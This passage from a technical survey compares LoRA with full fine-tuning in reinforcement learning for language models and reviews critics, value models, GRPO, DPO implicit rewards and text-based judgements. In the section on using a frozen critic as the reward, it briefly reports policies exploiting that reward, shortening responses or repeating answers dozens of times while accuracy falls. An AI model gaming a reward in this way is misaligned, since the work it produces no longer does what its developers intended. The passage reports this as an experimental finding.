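Full fine-tuning reached 77.3% with the same random seed. Larger batches did not prevent the collapse, and at twice the batch size, rank 64 also failed in both seeds tried. However, these experiments used one learning rate for every rank and made a single pass over the problems. Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate for each rank and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The collapse therefore seems to depend on the training settings as a whole, and rank 128 is not a general limit. Santacroce and colleagues also used rank 128 without such a collapse,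 but their models had already had supervised training.

Outside maths, the evidence is less favourable to LoRA. Kazakov and Javat's rank-8 adapter solved 11.8% of logic puzzles, while full fine-tuning solved 19.1%, in one run each. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models on rewards from language models that graded each response against a list of criteria. Three versions of the reward led to scores of 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with full fine-tuning, but all three led to 0.295 with rank-32 adapters.

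*Judging the Judges* attributes this to a lack of capacity in the adapter. If Thinking Machines Lab's count is even roughly right, a poor learning rate or too little training is a more likely cause. Either way, if an adapter can hide the difference between a good reward and a worse one, it could also hide the difference between a shared critic and a separate one when experiments compare the two.

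### Reward models and critics

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used adapters for the reward model, the policy and a separate value model. Their reward models lost little accuracy compared with full training. With PaLM 2 S, a mid-sized Google model, reward models with rank-4 adapters classified 78.7% of harmlessness comparisons correctly, compared with 76.6% for full training. For helpfulness, accuracy was 82.2% with adapters and 83.2% with full training.

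The next table shows the policies' scores after reinforcement learning with the same model. The scores are the share of harmless responses, the win rate against a baseline for helpfulness and summaries, and the share of correct actions in operating a phone.

| Task | Before RL | Full training | Rank 1 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 75.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Helpful responses | 50% | 63.0% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
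| Reddit summaries | 50% | 87% | 85% | 86.5% |
| Message summaries | 50% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Phone operation | 77.7% | 81.6% | 77.7% | 86.4% |

Rank 16 nearly matched or beat full training on every task. Rank 1 fell 5 points short on helpfulness and gained nothing on phone operation, which seems to contradict the 2025 finding. Sidahmed and colleagues put adapters only on the attention layers, a placement that Thinking Machines Lab found to be worse. They also gave the policy and the value model the same rank in every run, so the value model may have caused the weak results at rank 1. Varying the two ranks separately would show which model needs more capacity.

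Low rank hurt performance more in the smallest model tested. On Reddit summaries, that model's policy won 31.7% of comparisons when trained with rank-16 adapters and 48.4% with full training. Adapters reduced peak memory by 20% to 26% during reinforcement learning and by 26% to 57% for reward models.

Learning rates can also decide comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning for scoring models. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates. They then chose both learning rates by the same search on one of the two architectures, and the gap there closed. Training LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4 points, while a meaningless sentence of the same length added nothing.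 This is a small parallel to the reward models that improved when they also learned to predict text.

A critic probably needs some trainable weights beneath its head when conditions change. *SLowRL* (2026) adapted a four-legged robot from simulation to the real world, and training worked best with adapters on both the actor and the critic. When the critic was frozen, its value estimates still reflected the simulator's physics, and the actor never converged on a good gait.

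### Faults in adapter-based PPO

Adapters can also make training fail without an error message. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran PPO on five models with 70 to 410 million parameters. In some versions of the standard software, loading an adapter from supervised fine-tuning into the PPO loop marked its weights as untrainable. The program still generated responses and computed losses, but the policy never changed. With this fault, a comparison of shared and separate critics would show no interference, because no gradient would reach the adapter.

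They fixed this by merging the fine-tuned adapter into the base weights and then attaching a new adapter, with *B* initialized to zero, for PPO. The merge also means that switching off the new adapter recovers the reference model, which is the fine-tuned model that the policy should stay close to. If PPO kept training the original adapter instead, switching it off would restore the pretrained model from before fine-tuning.

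Haque and colleagues also found that low numerical precision could corrupt the ratio ρ in the PPO loss, a token's new probability divided by its old one. PPO computes this ratio from the difference between two nearly equal logarithms. Because bfloat16 keeps only about two or three significant digits, the rounding error can be larger than that difference. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, ratios sometimes exceeded a million within the first few updates. The team switched the whole PPO loop to 32-bit numbers, skipped batches with an average ratio above 5, and restored the last good weights whenever an update produced invalid values.

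## Avoiding a shared value head: separate value networks, no value network, and judgements expressed as text

If the policy and critic share no weights, training one cannot interfere with the other through shared layers. But a second network takes nearly as much compute to train as the language model, so many developers have dropped the critic. Others have tried to make the second network more useful, or have replaced the value head with an output the language model already produces, such as token probabilities.

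### The cost of a second network

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, calculated how much compute and memory a separate critic adds to PPO. For a model with *P* weights and a batch of *T* tokens, a forward pass takes about 2*PT* operations, and a forward and backward pass together take about 6*PT*. After generating the responses, PPO runs both the actor and the critic forward once and then updates both. If the two networks are the same size, this takes about 16*PT* operations, half of them for the critic. A network also needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight in training, but only 2 when frozen. A 4-billion-parameter critic therefore needs about 64 GB in training and 8 GB when frozen.

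In their own PPO runs with a model of that size, a typical step took 582 seconds. Computing the values took 38 seconds and updating the critic took 151, so the critic used about a third of the time. One way to reduce this time is to train only part of the critic, as S3AC does by freezing the critic's attention layers. Another is to finish training the critic before policy training starts.

### A value model trained in advance

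Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, took the second approach, which they call Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO). They argue that a critic learns nothing about people's preferences that was not already in the reward model's training data, so they train a value model directly on that data. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, contains scored responses from several language models. The loss compares the predictions at neighbouring tokens:

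$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_t + \gamma Q_{t+1} - Q_t)^2\big]$$

Here $Q_t$ is the predicted value once the response includes token *t*, and γ discounts later rewards. The reward $r_t$ is zero except at the last token, so the final score gradually spreads backwards through the response. The team then freezes the value model and trains the policy with PPO's clipped loss, using the value model's output as the advantage.

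The value of an unfinished answer depends on which model finishes it, since some models correct their own mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore also give their value model sample answers from the policy, which carry some information about how that policy behaves. They prove that the value model can replace the usual critic, but the proof assumes that its predictions stay accurate for the current policy. They acknowledge that this assumption might fail as the policy changes.

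The table shows their scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The team fine-tuned the two base models on example answers before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10.3 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
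| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 39.2 |

DVPO scored best every time, although its lead over PPO was only 0.1 points in one case and the scores have no error bars. It also used 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time. The policies apparently did not drift far enough to make the frozen value model useless.

With Llama 3 8B, the value model was 68.1% accurate on held-out UltraFeedback data, compared with 60.6% for the critic from PPO. This test favours the value model because it had trained on responses from many models, while the critic had learned to predict the returns of a single policy. On prompts from a different dataset, the value model was still more accurate, at 63.3% compared with 57.5%.

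### Tracking how value changes within a response

A critic is supposed to help PPO tell good tokens from bad ones in the same response. If $V_t$ is the predicted value just before token *t* and *R* is the final reward, the simplest advantage is $R - V_t$. For two neighbouring tokens, the reward cancels:

$$A_t - A_{t+1} = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Only changes in the predicted value can therefore give one token more credit than another.

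Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether PPO's critics correctly predict changes in the chance of success during a response. They picked nine points in each response, had the policy finish the response 128 times from each point, and used the share of correct endings as the true value. In one maths solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic predicted a rise of 4 points. Across many responses, the critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than guessing.

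Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), keeps the separate critic but changes how it computes a value. By Bayes' rule, each new token changes the log-odds of success by a simple amount:

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{\Pr(\text{token } t\mid \text{success})}{\Pr(\text{token } t\mid \text{failure})}$$

Suppose the value is 0.5 and the next token is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. The odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the value rises to 0.67. TPPO's critic outputs one number $c_i$ at each position and adds them up:

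$$V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\le t} c_i\Big)$$

It learns only from the final result, through a cross-entropy loss, so nobody has to label individual steps. The next table shows average accuracy on seven sets of maths problems.

| Model | Responses per prompt | GRPO | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | – | 37.4% | 44.9% |
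| Qwen3-4B | 1 | – | 54.0% | 64.1% |

These gains are large, and their source is not obvious. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy with the same loss, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary critic. The gap was much larger during full training, when the sign of TPPO's advantage matched the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did.

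The sigmoid σ may explain much of that improvement. An ordinary PPO critic can predict a value above 1, which gives a correct response a negative advantage. The sigmoid keeps the value between 0 and 1, so correct responses get positive advantages and wrong ones negative, even when the prediction is poor. An ordinary critic with a sigmoid and a cross-entropy loss improved on PPO but remained behind TPPO, so adding up the increments seems to help as well.

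### Using the critic as the reward

Li and colleagues also gave the critic a second job. In their Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), a frozen critic supplies both the value predictions and the reward. They first ran ordinary PPO on maths problems for 800 steps, using 563,200 responses that a program had marked right or wrong. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the reward

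$$\hat r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > 0.52\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *v* is the critic's value at the last token and *b*(ℓ) corrects for the response's length ℓ. The correction is necessary because the critic scores longer responses lower even when they are equally correct. When the team used the uncorrected value as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and its accuracy on validation problems fell by 17 points.

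The cut-off matters too. With a length correction but no cut-off, accuracy on AIME 2026 competition problems rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, higher than PPO ever reached with true labels, and then fell to 16.2%. By then the model was repeating its answer an average of 68 times per response. The binary reward prevented this collapse. After 300 steps, the average on four tests was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with true labels and 40.0% for the starting model. Because PPO gained so little here, the similar scores are weak evidence that the critic can replace the labels.

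Freezing the critic shortened each step from 582 to 421 seconds and saved 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. Preparing the critic took 939 GPU-hours, so it would take about nine such runs to save that much, although the same preparation also produced the policy that all the runs started from.

The paper also disputes the claim that PPO becomes unstable when responses contain long reasoning, which is a common reason for abandoning critics. Li and colleagues blame the instability on the number of updates made on each batch. They reviewed 74 of their own runs and counted a run as failed if the randomness of the policy's output collapsed or grew out of control. Of the 29 runs with several updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. None of those 8 failures was ordinary PPO with a critic in training.

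This shows that PPO with a trained critic can be stable on long reasoning. It is less certain that the number of updates made the difference, because the runs also differed in their starting models, length limits, clipping and rewards. Every critic was a separate network, so the result does not show that a shared value head would be stable too. Anyone comparing shared and separate critics could mistake instability caused by several updates per batch for interference.

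### Replacing the critic with an average

GRPO does without a value function. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response *i* is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Computing advantages this way avoids both a value loss that could interfere with language modelling and a second network to train.

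However, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a model makes a mistake and later corrects it, GRPO rewards the mistake along with the correction. How much this matters depends on whether a critic would have done better. In the maths experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary PPO critics failed to identify which steps helped, and GRPO slightly outperformed PPO. But in Liang and colleagues' household tasks, agents with a shared critic did far better than agents trained with GRPO.

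GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group will be wrong about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and their advantages will all be zero. With only one response per prompt, the advantage is always zero. A critic can still provide nonzero advantages in both cases, and TPPO worked nearly as well with one response per prompt as with eight.

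Huang and colleagues consider the extra responses GRPO's main computational burden, since generating *n* responses takes *n* times as much computation as generating one. But many developers also sample several responses per prompt with PPO. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both sampled eight in their main PPO experiments, so switching to GRPO would have saved them the time spent on the critic without requiring extra sampling.

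A model trained with GRPO also lacks a component that can score an unfinished response, which tree search needs. The search could finish each candidate several times and count the successes, but that is slow. Search has to choose between attempts at the same problem, and a critic like the one from RFPO would be of little use for discarding bad attempts early. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, that critic ranked the right one higher 53% of the time after 256 tokens, 60% after 1,024 and 84% after 4,096. When the attempts came from different problems, it ranked the right one higher 96% of the time after only 256 tokens, because it could distinguish hard problems from easy ones.

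### The model's own probabilities as the reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a value head or a separate reward model. It relies on the same relation between a reward and its best policy that Yang and colleagues used to derive their text loss, but treats the model in training, π, as that best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

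Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The reward is high if training has made the response more probable. The full relation includes another term, β log *Z*(*x*), but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the pairwise loss. One head and one loss train the model both to judge and to write. The two abilities are more closely linked than with a value head, because training can't change the model's judgement of a response without also changing the probability that the model writes that response.

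Such implicit reward models tend to rank responses less accurately than models with a linear value head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same starting models, data and pairwise loss. They trained small models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested the models on paraphrases.

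| Responses, on new statements | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 1.9% is far worse than guessing. The implicit reward models had learned to score agreement higher than disagreement in the original wording, but they almost always scored disagreement higher when both were paraphrased.

A simplified case helps explain why they generalise so badly. Suppose each response is one token and the hidden states stay fixed. The pairwise loss then depends only on the difference between two logits. Training on the pair "yes" and "no" changes only the rows for those two tokens in the language-modelling matrix *W*. The rewards of "sure" and "never" shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. A linear head instead computes its score from the hidden state after the response. If the states after "yes"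 and "sure" are similar, raising the score for one also raises the score for the other.

Razin and colleagues showed that the effect can reverse for longer responses. Raising the probability of one token can lower the reward of another token that would fit in the same place, even if the two mean the same thing. In this measured case, learning to judge distorted what a model was likely to write, although the measurements involved only a few short responses and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

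The team found a similar but milder pattern with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Implicit reward models usually did worse when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the test responses, but they did as well or better when the test moved from general chat to maths or code.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that implicit reward models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so having to learn both is probably not why they do badly. The experiment used a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find: a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the linear head's 98.0%, but could not produce any. It only had to raise the probability of valid routes relative to invalid ones, and valid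 routes could still be extremely improbable. Even when judging and writing share every weight and the output layer, skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

### Judgements written as text

A language model can also state its judgement in words. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trains a model to read a solution and write whether it is correct, sometimes after reasoning about it first. The same model also learns to write correct solutions:

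$$L = L_{\text{LM}}(\text{judgements}) + \lambda\,L_{\text{LM}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

Both terms are ordinary next-token losses. At test time, the probability of the word "Yes" serves as the score.

If the model answers immediately, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are the difference between two logits, so the verdict works much like the linear value head that Liang and colleagues made from two vocabulary entries. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about linear heads also hold for generative verifiers. Written reasoning adds computation before the verdict, but the model has to generate it for every response it judges, which would be slow in tree search.

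Writing judgements as text solves two of the problems that a value head creates. It adds no new head with random weights that would send large, arbitrary gradients into the trunk, and the units of the reward no longer matter. But the balance between the tasks can still be wrong. If training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a one-word verdict contributes very little to the loss compared with a 200-token solution.

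When judgements are expressed as text, the gradient for judging can still oppose the gradient for writing solutions, as a value gradient can, because both tasks use the same weights. This conflict can also occur in the language-modelling head, which an ordinary value loss doesn't update unless the head shares its weights with the input embeddings.

Whether learning to judge text helps or harms a model's writing therefore has to be tested by experiment. *Generative Verifiers* argues that the two tasks can improve each other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained to check their own answers also got better at solving problems, and on several benchmarks matched models trained to solve problems directly, but that training models to solve problems did not make them better at checking. Papers on unified models that keep a scalar output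 have mostly not measured how learning to judge affects writing.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces an agent's critic with written criticism. One language model fills every role, with a different prompt for each. In one example, a customer asks a shop's agent to change an item in an order, and the shop's rules allow only one change per order.

1. The model chooses an action, which is to change the item.
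2. It predicts what will happen next and judges the action. Here it predicts that the customer will ask for another change, which will fail, and concludes that the action was a mistake.
3. It rewrites the action in light of this criticism, and asks the customer to confirm that nothing else needs changing.

Training makes the model more likely to choose the rewritten action straight away. It also improves the predictions, using targets written by a slowly updated copy of the model that is given what happened next. The policy loss and the prediction loss are both next-token losses on text the model has generated, so the method doesn't need advantages or a policy gradient.

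The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, and training used only the retail ones.

| Model and method | Hard maths | Twenty Questions | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written criticism | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
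| QwQ 32B, PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B, GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ 32B, written criticism | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

Written criticism did best on every multi-turn task, although it predicted results less accurately than a scalar critic. Hong and colleagues had another language model convert each criticism into a probability of success. On retail tasks, these probabilities explained 33% of the variance in the results, compared with 41% for a scalar critic trained on the same attempts and 18% for criticism from an untrained model. Written criticism probably did better because it can describe what the policy should change, which a single number cannot do.

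Because one model filled all these roles, it became worse during training at following the prompts for roles it did not train on directly, such as rewriting an action. The score eventually collapsed to zero in every run, so the team stopped training before the problem became noticeable. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour in those roles prevented the collapse, but training for longer brought little further improvement.

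The experiments do not show which loss caused the forgetting. The damage to the model's other abilities may have come from learning to criticise or from repeated training on its own rewritten actions. Training the critic in a separate copy of the model would help distinguish these causes. If the policy still collapsed, competition between judging and acting would not be the main cause.
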